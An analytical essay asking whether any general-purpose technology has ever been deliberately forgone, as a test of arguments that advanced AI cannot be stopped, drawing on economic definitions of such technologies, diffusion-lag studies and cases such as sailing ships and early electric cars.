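# Has Any General-Purpose Technology Been Given Up? Testing the Missing Precedent for Forgoing Advanced AI

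## The claim that no general-purpose technology has ever been given up

A general-purpose technology spreads through most of an economy, keeps improving, and makes many further inventions possible. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. In an article that places AI in the same class, the Washington think tank CEPA points out that early steam engines were inefficient and that their real benefits appeared only after people had built the factories and railways to use them. Electricity changed manufacturing, communication and city life.

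People who doubt that the world could stop developing advanced AI often appeal to the history of this class. Governments have abandoned particular weapons and restricted particular medical techniques, they say, but nobody has ever given up anything like steam or electricity. This is the no-precedent claim, and the argument that starts from it is short:

1. No society has ever deliberately and durably given up a general-purpose technology.
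2. Advanced AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. Therefore the world will not, or cannot, forgo advanced AI.

To forgo a technology is to decide not to develop or use it although one could, and to keep to the decision.

The argument needs a further assumption to connect Premise 1, which concerns the past, to the conclusion, which concerns the future. Induction might provide it, since a long run of cases without an exception makes an exception in the next case improbable. How improbable depends on the number of cases and on how many of these technologies anybody seriously tried to give up. A thousand years in which nobody wished to abandon the waterwheel would be poor evidence about what happens when somebody does. A defender of the argument can instead name a mechanism, which is nearly always that whoever abstains falls behind competitors who do not. A good mechanism supports the conclusion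 better than a count of cases, but then the historical record serves mainly to test the mechanism, and a few close cases are more useful than a long list.

### Impossible, unlikely, or only delayable

The phrase "will not, or cannot" covers at least three conclusions, and writers slide between them.

- **Impossible**: no decision open to governments or companies could prevent the development of advanced AI.
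- **Unlikely**: they could prevent it, but they probably will not.
- **Only delayable**: they can postpone it, perhaps for a long time, but it will come.

The version of the argument that says forgoing advanced AI is impossible is the most vulnerable. One clear case of a forgone general-purpose technology would refute any general law behind it, and even a record with no exceptions would not establish it, since unprecedented things do happen. The version that says forgoing advanced AI is unlikely can survive a counterexample or two, but it is a statement of probability, so anyone who holds it should give a number or at least a range.

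The delay version of the claim sounds modest but is the hardest to test, because its defender can count any ban still in force as a postponement that has not ended. It also concedes that a technology can be delayed. If a delay can last forty years, that may be all that people who want a pause on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) are asking for.

### Suleyman on containment

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. His 2023 bestseller *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, brought the argument to a wide audience. The book holds that almost every foundational technology follows a single law: it "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates, far and wide." It defines a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology around a new general-purpose technology. The coming wave centres on two, AI and synthetic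 biology (the design and engineering of organisms). The book therefore contains both premises, but it qualifies the first with "almost" and applies it to a much wider class of technologies than steam and electricity, one that includes pickaxes, pottery and photography.

They doubt that containment is possible. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. That is far broader than forgoing a technology. A state that licenses and inspects its reactors is containing nuclear power, but it has not given nuclear power up. Evidence that societies cannot forgo a technology is therefore not by itself evidence that they cannot contain it.

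Suleyman's book contains all three strengths of the conclusion. Its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but the chapter itself says more cautiously that containment appears impossible as things stand today. Asked whether a series of moratoriums could work, a question he poses himself, Suleyman answers "Unlikely". Later he allows for delay. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, reviewing the book in "AI's Wave" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quote him as writing that the wave "can be slowed, at least for some period of time", and slowing it is one of the ten steps he recommends. He also insists that containment must be possible and that he would like nothing better than to be wrong. The book is therefore a warning, and citations of it for the claim that containment is impossible rest mostly on a chapter title.

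Some of his reasons support the conclusion better than others. He finds it difficult to see how anyone could persuade states or corporations to give up such valuable powers unilaterally. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out rivals stopping together, as treaties are meant to allow. He adds that stagnant societies tend to collapse, so a ban would itself be dangerous. That is a reason not to want a ban, but it has little bearing on whether one would hold. He makes a more relevant point in a remark that Mitcham and Fuchs also quote, that containing a technology like AI will always be much harder than containing "a constrained, single-task technology". The generality of the technology helps explain this, because more uses mean more people with something to lose from a restriction. The reviewers are less impressed by his metaphor of waves, which they expect professional historians of technology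 to find simplistic.

Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception to the pattern. According to the website Prometheus Root's summary of his book, they spread slowly only because they require rare materials and vast capital and threaten both sides with annihilation, and AI and synthetic biology share none of these constraints. The claim about capital is disputable for frontier AI, which companies train in very large data centres. Premise 1 stands even if one grants the exception in full, because a bomb is not a general-purpose technology.

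### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, make the claim more bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain choosing a destination, and say that people who put barriers in its way will "only delay the inevitable". Their main thesis is that attempts to stop a technology are bound to fail if it quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage. They argue that advanced AI meets this condition because a machine can in principle perform any task, and a nation that declined to adopt it would soon fall far behind. They accept that governments may manage to delay or regulate such a technology, but write that forgoing it entirely "seems to be beyond our capabilities".

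Supporters of the claim cite simultaneous discovery, the tendency of inventions to appear in several places at once as soon as they become feasible, and a list of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not contain the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. These restrictions did fail, but none of these governments was trying to forgo the technology. Britain, for example, wanted to keep using its machines while denying them to others. The cases are good evidence that a state struggles to keep a useful technology to itself, but much weaker evidence about states that decide to do without one.

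Barnett and his colleagues also answer two apparent counterexamples. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and other sources do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost, and that human cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to yield a competitive advantage, while only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Both replies are reasonable, but together they reveal a weakness in the thesis. It covers only technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage, and one can nearly always conclude afterwards that a forgone technology lacked one. The thesis is a definite claim only if somebody can judge the advantage beforehand, without looking at whether the technology spread.

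Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test, since many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit them. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons the closest thing to a success in controlling a technology. The two sides may agree on the facts but differ over whether control has failed once several states have the technology, or has succeeded if most of the states that could have acquired it have not.

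Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its founders argue that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Suleyman also earns his living from AI, and concedes that his background biases him about its importance. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check the cases one by one. The founders' invitation to accelerate full automation also implies that its timing depends on what people choose to do, and timing is most of what advocates of a pause are asking about.

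### Bans as postponements

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, tried to quantify the claim that technologies can be delayed but not given up. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, he looked for every large-scale prohibition of the last thousand years, which he defined as an official injunction against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a culture. He found about 40 and concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements." A handful lasted for centuries, at a time when technology itself took centuries to change, and later ones were shorter.

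The data cannot support that conclusion, because Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that had already ended, which excludes any permanent ban. Kelly also lists electricity, automobiles and computers, alongside crossbows and bathtubs, as things that some society banned on a wide scale. If he is right, people have at least tried to refuse general-purpose technologies, and premise 1 is more than a report that nobody ever tried.

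Within the AI industry the delay version gained ground during 2026. In a January essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", Quartz reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read him as saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. By September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI were all saying that AI development needed to slow down, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible; shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions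 of themselves harder still. Each would slow or restrict AI without requiring anyone to forgo it. The reporters list competition at home and abroad and the pursuit of profit as obstacles, much as Suleyman does, and add opposition from President Trump.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

The opposing position is older than any of these texts. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves. He did not believe anyone could build a shield against such technologies, so he concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". The legal scholar Matthijs Maas quotes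 this sentence in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) and adds that Joy had the control of nuclear and biological weapons in mind as a model. Joy asked what it would be wise to do, but that question is pointless if relinquishment is impossible, as one version of the no-precedent argument claims.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared many of Joy's fears but called the relinquishment of technological advance "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He argued that nobody could simply cancel nanotechnology, because a great many groups were pursuing it for different ends as part of a general trend towards smaller devices. A broad ban, he thought, would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible. Yet he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and endorsed a proposed guideline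 under which nanotechnologists would not build physical things able to replicate themselves in a natural environment. By his account, he and Joy differed only over how much of a technology can be given up while keeping the rest, which is also the subject of much of the present dispute about AI.

Maas offers historical cases against the pessimists. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, several powers gave up radiological weapons, and nuclear-powered aircraft never entered service. These cases refute the loose version of premise 1, that nobody ever gives up anything powerful. They do not refute the careful version, which is about general-purpose technologies, because nearly all his cases of deliberate abandonment are single weapons or single projects. The closest to an exception is OGAS, a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee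 cancelled, but the Soviet Union kept its computers. Maas does not expect restraint over AI to be easy. Past restraint was more likely where one institution owned the technology, where the public disliked it, or where development was long and promised no profitable product along the way, and he thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

Joy's successors ask for something narrower and dispute a different part of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a ban on research and development of more advanced AI that would leave today's chatbots in use and allow supervised medical AI. It adds that a superintelligence that kills everyone does not benefit whoever builds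 it. If they are right about that, and if governments come to believe it, the Mechanize thesis does not apply, because the overwhelming advantage it depends on would not exist. Both conditions are very uncertain, but they shift the disagreement from whether humanity can restrain a technology to what the people in charge think the technology will do to them.

### What a judge of the argument has to settle

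A loose answer to an early question can decide the later ones unnoticed, so the order is important.

1. Which technologies belong to the class? If wide adoption is part of the definition, nothing forgone can ever qualify, and premise 1 is true but empty.
2. What counts as giving one up? Total abandonment is the strictest standard; a restriction that holds progress well below its likely course for decades is a looser one.
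3. What happened when people tried? The cases run from ocean ships, printing and firearms through steam, railways, electricity and cars to nuclear power, computing and biotechnology.
4. Why did local bans fail, and would competition between states undo an agreement among the competitors as well?
5. How many technologies did people drop so early that little or no record survives?
6. Is advanced AI a general-purpose technology, and how does it compare with the weapons and techniques that societies did forgo?
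7. What would a pause on frontier AI forgo: AI as a whole, or only the next and more capable models?
8. Given all this, how far should the missing precedent move a forecast?

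## Deciding which technologies belong to the class

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1992 working paper, published as a journal article in 1995. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) summarises their criteria as the three already given: wide spread, steady improvement and help with further invention.

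The last of these creates a feedback loop, as factory electrification shows. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long central shaft that powered all the machines. Around 1900, many New England textile firms electrified by replacing the engine with a motor and keeping the shaft. Engineers then gave each machine its own motor. The machines that needed the most power no longer had to stand nearest the shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order the work was done, which helped to make Ford's assembly line possible. Each such invention increased demand for electricity, which justified larger power stations and wider networks. Electricity became cheaper, and further uses became worth inventing, from refrigerators to washing machines. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that progress in either the core technology or its applications raises the return to invention in the other.

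A society that gives up such a technology therefore loses both its present uses and future inventions that nobody can yet list. A restriction that shrinks the market for applications also weakens the incentive to improve the core technology, and so may slow its development without prohibiting it.

### Six characteristics

In 2018 Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expanded the definition to six characteristics, all of which a member of the class must have:

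1. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers help engineers to design the chips for better computers.
2. It enables many inventions that are not part of it, as electricity enabled the computer.
3. Some of those inventions transform economic, political or social life.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has a wide range of applications.
6. It begins in a crude form, often with a narrow use, and grows more complex.

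They use "no close substitutes" to mean that no other combination of technologies could produce most of the applications, and that the applications would not work at all without the technology. Their thought experiment is to imagine that electricity disappeared and everyone turned to the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope. The number of technologies lost roughly measures how general electricity has become.

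Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject this criterion. They argue that nearly every technology in the class has at least imperfect substitutes, and that gas and electricity companies competed hard for the household market in the 1930s. Their definition keeps the criteria of scope for improvement and variety of uses, and adds three kinds of complementarity: with other technologies, with innovation in other fields, and with the labour and other inputs of the industries that adopt the technology.

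The disagreement is partly about when in its history a technology is assessed. When electricity was new, gas already lit homes and steam already drove factories, so most of electricity's early uses had a tolerable alternative. A century later, thousands of products depended on it. A technology loses its substitutes as people build on it, so a society has more alternatives if it decides early whether to give the technology up.

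The requirement that a technology have no close substitutes is the most important of the six for the no-precedent claim, because it comes close to selecting for technologies that are hard to give up. The availability of coal and gas may well explain why nuclear power was easy to restrict, as Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize say. But if the definition excludes technologies with close substitutes, it removes the ones that are easiest to forgo, and the claim becomes partly true by definition. It is better to leave substitutes out of the definition and use them afterwards to explain why some technologies were easier to restrict than others.

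The sixth characteristic creates a different difficulty, because a technology can take decades to become general-purpose. Bekar et al. say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no agreed moment of change in between. Steam took longer. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, point out that Thomas Newcomen's engine dates from 1712, yet in 1870 two thirds of steam power was still concentrated in coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture. In its first half century the steam engine was a mine pump, so abandoning it then would not have meant giving up a general-purpose technology.

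Some candidates never become general-purpose technologies. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right features, according to Bekar and colleagues, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread. Requiring wide use could make premise 1 empty, but that risk is smaller where one country refused a technology that others adopted, because the others' experience shows what the technology could become. Observers recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early on, but did not foresee how many uses the computer and the internet would have.

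### Many uses, or one use found everywhere

Bekar and his co-authors condense the six characteristics into two alternative definitions that differ in one phrase. A general-purpose technology "has many uses across most of the economy" under the narrower definition and "is widely used across most of the economy" under the broader one. Both also require it to improve in efficiency and range and to enable a cascade of further inventions.

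Electricity satisfies both definitions. A railway only moves people and goods, but nearly every industry has something to move, so it satisfies only the broader definition. So do the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship, the car and the aeroplane. The three economists prefer the broader definition because they want to study how several such technologies overlap, compete and replace one another, and a very short list usually leaves just one per era.

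The ship is their hardest case. Fifteenth-century shipbuilders combined three known types of sail and replaced overlapping hull planks with planks laid edge to edge and sealed with caulking, which produced ships that could cross oceans in rough weather. These ships made worldwide trade affordable, and joint-stock companies and marine insurance developed alongside it. They also let Europeans extend colonial rule overseas. Nothing could replace them until the iron steamship. Some of their effects were indirect. Compasses behaved oddly on Atlantic crossings, which drew attention to magnetism, and the science of magnetism later contributed to electric power.

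The economic historian Joel Mokyr was not persuaded by the broader class. In a review of an earlier book by the same three economists, Mokyr (2006) observed that ships and presses each produce one kind of output that has many uses, whereas electric power and microprocessors go directly into making other goods. He asked why, if the wheel belongs to the class, the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever do not. The screw is part of almost every machine, yet it is not on the book's list. He also doubted that "factory production" is a technique. The reader has to decide how many complementary techniques are enough.

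Bekar and colleagues later answered that screws have close substitutes. That answer depends on the fourth characteristic, so anyone who drops it needs another reason to exclude screws. The best reason is probably that screws, unlike ships or dynamos, have changed little over a long time. This is a matter of judgement, and the boundary of the broader class will remain imprecise.

### Whether economy-wide effects belong in the definition

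Jovanovic and Rousseau define general-purpose technologies partly by their effects. They write that economists usually reserve the term for changes that transform both household life and the way firms do business, and they name steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology as common examples. They start the era of such a technology when it reaches one per cent of use in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. By that rule, Thomas Edison's New York power station of 1882 predates the electricity era.

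Writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) defines a general-purpose technology as one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. A ban on a type of bulb should not count as a precedent for giving up a general-purpose technology, because it gives up only an application of electricity.

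Bekar and his co-authors deliberately leave economy-wide effects out of the definition. They argue that if the class contained only technologies that had large effects, no one could use it to ask whether such technologies always have them. Their test case is the laser, which has the characteristics that define the class but did not have those large effects. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, and many later inventions would have been impossible without them. But lasers fitted into the existing economy without anyone having to rebuild factories or cities, and they did not bring the upheaval that steam and electricity did.

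Defining the class by characteristics rather than effects also suits a test of the no-precedent claim, because it at least allows an investigator to find a member of the class that some society restricted. A technology has economy-wide effects only after people have adopted it widely, so a definition by effects picks out the technologies that nobody held back.

### Three members or twenty-four

The economic historian Alexander Field compared eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies. Ristuccia and Solomou report that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all of them. Some scholars accept only these three since the industrial revolution.

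At the other extreme, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar count 24 general-purpose technologies in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, which Mokyr reviewed. The list runs from the domestication of plants and animals to nanotechnology, and includes writing, bronze, the waterwheel, railways, lean production and biotechnology.

*Military Procurement and Technology Development* (2005), by the economist Vernon Ruttan, discusses five general-purpose technologies that American military spending helped to create: aircraft, nuclear energy, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. His 2006 book on the same theme adds mass production with interchangeable parts. He calls nuclear power a "clear cut example" of an important general-purpose technology that would not exist without the military. Ruttan chose his cases for their military origins, so the absence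 of railways and printing from his list doesn't imply that they aren't general-purpose technologies.

| Candidate counterexample | Steam, electricity and IT only | Jovanovic and Rousseau | *Economic Transformations* | Ruttan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going sailing ships | No | No | Yes | Not considered |
| Printing | No | No | Yes | Not considered |
| Firearms | No | No | No | Not considered |
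| Steam power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not considered |
| Railways | No | No | Yes | Not considered |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not considered |
| Cars | No | The engine only | Yes | Not considered |
| Nuclear power | No | No | No | Yes |
| Computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biotechnology | No | No | Yes | Not considered |

Two entries need qualification. The ship in *Economic Transformations* is a particular design with European and other forerunners, so China's great fleets of the early fifteenth century count only if the entry is read generously. Whether nuclear power belongs depends on how broadly it is described. As a source of electricity, it competes with coal and gas, and according to Ruttan, the utilities that bought reactors regarded them as just another way to boil water. It looks more general if the description includes driving submarines and making isotopes for medicine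 and industry. Ruttan sets out no criteria that would settle whether it qualifies.

The choice of unit also matters in biotechnology. Bekar and colleagues treat the whole body of knowledge about manipulating genes as the general-purpose technology, but note that other researchers apply the term only to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining fragments of DNA. A lasting halt to that technique would be a precedent only under the narrower definition, because the broader one counts it as a single branch of the technology.

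The short list is safest for defenders of the no-precedent claim because it excludes most of the promising counterexamples. But three technologies without an exception are thin evidence about a fourth. The long list offers more cases to generalise from, though it also includes ships, printing and biotechnology, where exceptions are more likely. Either list is defensible if the same definition applies to both nuclear power and advanced AI. If defenders dismiss nuclear power because it fails a strict definition, then admit advanced AI on a looser one because it shows promise, Premises 1 and 2 are about different classes and no conclusion follows from them.

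The broader of Bekar and his co-authors' definitions is the better starting point for testing the claim, without the condition about substitutes and with nuclear power as a disputed member. An investigator can then check whether the result also holds for the short list. Firearms are on none of the lists, which limits what their history can show about premise 1, although it may still help explain how competition between states works.

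### Field's objection and the test of electricity

Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. He points out that the cotton gin arguably had large economic effects despite having a single purpose, while the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose and made little difference. He also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough history in common to belong in one category.

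Bekar and his co-authors reply that the pen has too many substitutes to qualify, and that nothing in their theory prevents a specialised machine from being important. They agree that technologies form a continuum from the very specific to the very general. But they say economists routinely divide such continua into groups, such as capital-intensive and labour-intensive industries, and that these groups are useful even though some industries fall near the line. Jovanovic and Rousseau similarly concede that most technologies have each of the three basic features to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree.

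This is a good defence of the concept for its original use in growth theory, but it gives less support to the no-precedent claim. We can generalise from steam and electricity to the next case only if the members of the class are similarly hard to give up, and economists did not choose them on that basis. Their shared features make them more likely to be hard to give up, but not equally so. Printing and electricity may both belong to the class and still differ greatly in what a ruler would lose by banning them.

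Other critics have tested electricity, the least disputed member of the class. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that chemical patents were cited by inventions in a wider range of fields than electrical patents were. Bekar and colleagues object, convincingly, that the patent for a television or a computer seldom mentions that the device needs electricity, and that factory owners never patented much of what they gained by rearranging their machines. They also argue that evidence can prove that a technology belongs to the class but cannot prove that it doesn't, except in narrowly bounded cases such as the pen. Anyone who takes that view should be slow to dismiss a counterexample on the grounds that it falls outside the class.

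Ristuccia and Solomou looked at productivity instead. They measured electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War, and asked whether output per worker grew faster as electricity spread.

Growth in the United States accelerated to an average of five per cent a year in the 1920s, far above earlier periods. Growth also accelerated in Britain and Japan, but across the whole interwar period. French growth rose in the 1920s and then stagnated. In Germany the annual rate rose from 2.1 per cent before 1914 to 2.81 per cent in 1925–38, too small a change to stand out from the period's fluctuations. Yet Britain, France and Germany had adopted electricity at a similar pace. Within Britain, the two economists compared 108 industries between 1930 and 1935 and found a correlation of only 0.22 between growth in electricity use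 per worker and growth in output per worker, which corresponds to about five per cent of the variation between industries. Five years in the middle of a depression is a short period, but the result is far from the uniform increase that many models predicted.

Some critics have concluded that the theory of general-purpose technologies has little power to predict growth. Bekar and colleagues reply that only the early models predicted a surge in growth. When firms keep adding capital without new technology, each additional machine contributes less, and growth eventually fades. A new general-purpose technology raises what the next machine contributes, but measured productivity may still rise, stay level or fall for a time, depending on how fast firms invest. The technology makes output higher than it would otherwise have been, though comparing growth rates before and after its arrival may not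 show this. In simulations of Bekar and colleagues' own model, growth did not consistently speed up or slow down when a single general-purpose technology arrived, partly because several such technologies were usually at different stages at once.

That reply keeps electricity in the class, but it weakens the link between membership and the competitive advantage on which the Mechanize argument depends. Steam took well over a century to become general. In the mid-1930s, the other four countries used about as much electricity per manufacturing worker as the United States had in 1920, a lag of about fifteen years. All of them were adopting electricity, so the comparison cannot show how much a country would have lost by forgoing it entirely, and the loss might have been enormous. But a technology can meet every standard definition of the class without giving its adopters a quick and overwhelming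 advantage, so that advantage has to be established separately in each case.

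## Deciding what counts as giving up or slowing a technology

A country may lack a technology because a ruler banned it, because nobody there could afford it, or because people had something better. Only the ban suggests that a society can refuse something useful. Anyone testing the no-precedent claim therefore has to record why a technology disappeared or arrived late, not just that it did.

The scale below has six outcomes. The bomb, the weather programmes and the sawmills come from Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog. The essay is part of a project that has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which Maas has not yet checked.

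| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never developed | People proposed it and could probably have built it, but nobody did | Edward Teller's 10-gigaton nuclear bomb |
| Abandoned after use | Users stopped without switching to an equivalent | Military weather control after the Vietnam War |
| Banned in one place | One authority prohibits it while others remain free to use it | Steam vehicles on some cities' streets before the 1890s |
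| Delayed | It arrives well after it could have | Mechanised sawmills in England |
| Restricted in some uses | The law allows it for some purposes only | Petrol taxis in Hamburg before the First World War |
| Replaced by something better | Users switch to another technology that does the job better | Ocean-going sailing ships |

These outcomes overlap. Hamburg's taxi ban was both local and limited to one use, and any effective ban causes some delay. The simplest approach is to record every outcome that applies and then ask five questions about the case.

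1. Who decided? It may have been a government, a group of states, a company or millions of separate buyers. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so in that case nobody decided at all.
2. Was the motive risk or cost? Giving up an unprofitable technology is easy. Nuclear-powered aircraft were both dangerous and expensive, so their cancellation is weak evidence that danger alone would have been enough.
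3. How much of the world did the decision cover? The relevant share is of those who could have developed or used the technology. A ban in a country that had no prospect of building it adds little.
4. How long did it last? A ban still in force after thirty years should go down as "at least thirty years".
5. What would have happened otherwise? This is the hardest question, because most technologies spread slowly even where nobody objects to them.

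### Telling a delay from ordinary slowness

The standard measurement of how slowly technologies spread comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). It covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, cars, electricity, telephones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so the two economists inferred the date from how its use later grew, using yearly figures such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars. In their model, after adjusting for national income and a steady trend, the logarithm of the amount in use grows in proportion to ln(*t* − *T*), where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. That curve is steep at first and then flattens. If growth is still slowing sharply in one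 country when it has nearly settled in another, the first country must have adopted the technology more recently. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention.

The method estimates that steam and motor ships, dated from an American patent of 1788, were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, which gives lags of 25 to 171 years. In a 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn, 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data gave plausible and precise estimates. The average lag in the draft was 47 years, but the median was 35 and the standard deviation 39, so few actual cases were close to the average. Two later studies with similar methods found similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, report 41 years for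 31.

When adoption lags are this long, a ten-year ban can easily go undetected. Fink and his colleagues estimate an average lag of 39 years for the car, so a country with that lag would have adopted it in 1924, counting from Gottlieb Daimler's vehicle of 1885. A ban from 1905 to 1915 would have delayed nothing, because it would have ended before adoption was due. A ban from 1924 to 1934 would have raised the lag to 49 years, but that is still unremarkable when a tenth of the countries in the sample took 66 years or more. The method is also not precise enough to detect the difference. Comin and Hobijn accept an estimate for cars if its standard error is below about 11 years, so the true date could be two decades earlier or later.

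A ban that began after adoption would be even harder to find, because the model has only one lag for each country and technology. The Second World War destroyed almost all of Japan's merchant fleet. As a result, the model fitted Japan's shipping badly, explaining only 14 per cent of its variation, but the estimated adoption date was still 1901. If the loss of nearly a whole fleet doesn't show up separately in the estimates, a ban in one city or province, diluted in national totals, is unlikely to.

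Newer technologies have shorter lags. Fink and colleagues put the average at 119 years for steam and motor ships, but six for the internet and two for fourth-generation mobile networks. A country that banned the internet for ten years would quickly stand out. A fixed number of years is therefore a poor measure of delay on its own, because ten years without a technology that normally spreads in five is a much stronger sign of restraint than ten years without steamships.

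The averages have two further defects as a baseline. These studies cover only technologies that spread widely, so they cannot show how often a promising technology failed to spread. The lags also include any delay that governments caused, so part of what looks like ordinary slowness may be deliberate. In Comin and Hobijn's model, barriers of every kind raise the cost of adoption, and the estimates do not separate the effect of a prohibition from that of poverty or bad roads.

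A better method is to compare a country that restricted a technology with similar countries that did not, and to check the timing of any gap between them. If the gap opens when the restriction begins and narrows after it ends, the restriction probably caused the gap. If the gap existed before the restriction, the coder should look for another cause.

### The sailing ship

Bekar and colleagues observe that the three-masted ship is one of the few general-purpose technologies to have almost completely disappeared. It dominated world trade for centuries, and then its use fell nearly to zero. A perfectly enforced worldwide ban would have produced the same decline, so the amount in use cannot by itself show whether a technology was given up.

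Steamships caused the decline of sail. According to a study abstract reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they freed trade routes from wind patterns and cut the cost and time of shipping, though by very different amounts on different routes. Shipowners switched one vessel at a time, for profit. The change covered nearly the whole world and has lasted. Without steam, the owners would have kept their sails. World trade grew rapidly during the change, so nobody had to forgo the transport that sailing ships had provided.

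Sailing ships should be coded as "replaced by something better", and the case is not evidence about whether societies can refuse a useful technology. But a society that gives up a technology will nearly always find some other way to do the work, so a determined sceptic could call every ban a replacement. The test should be whether users would have switched without the restriction. Sailing-ship owners plainly would have, since they switched when there was no restriction.

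### The electric car

In 1900 petrol cars made up only about a fifth of American car production, and electric and steam cars made up the rest, according to Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Within a decade or so petrol cars dominated. Maas lists this as a delay to electric cars and attributes it to culture, saying that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A critic of Maas's essay found this explanation deeply implausible and blamed batteries, which he said could not compete with petrol until the recent lithium-ion designs.

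The early market for electric cars was tiny. The historian Mom (1997), in *Das ‚Scheitern‘ des frühen Elektromobils (1895-1925)*, estimates that Americans privately owned about 700 electric cars in 1900, and that taxis and exports accounted for most of the electric vehicles in that year's census. He rejects both purely technical and purely cultural explanations of the early electric car's "failure".

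The early electric taxis failed because of their batteries. Companies in London and Paris tried them between 1896 and 1900, but the fragile lead plates could not withstand the paving and constant use. By about 1910 batteries were good enough for well-run fleets. About 80 electric taxis worked in Amsterdam between 1909 and 1926, and American firms ran about 12,000 electric trucks. But private owners had no charging depot or trained staff to look after the battery, which deteriorated if they seldom drove. An electric car also could not go both fast and far on one charge. The critic is therefore right about the first few years but only partly right about the later ones.

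The argument that electric cars declined because they were seen as feminine has weaker support. Taalbi (2025), in *On the gendering of the early American electric car*, found that early advertisements were aimed at businessmen and family men, and that makers turned to women as their market share fell. *Electric cars were once marketed as 'women's cars'*, Taalbi's popular account of the same research, reports that 22 per cent of electric models targeted women in 1900–04, against 77 per cent in the 1910s. The feminine image was therefore a result of the decline, although Taalbi thinks it made a recovery harder.

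Touring is a stronger explanation. IEEE History Center's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025) lists it alongside the electric self-starter for petrol engines and Ford's cheap mass production. Mom describes motorists who enjoyed even the breakdowns, and quotes one who complained in 1907 that there was "not much sport in driving an electric carriage". But a taste for touring counts against a car mainly if its range is short, so the effects of culture and batteries are hard to separate here.

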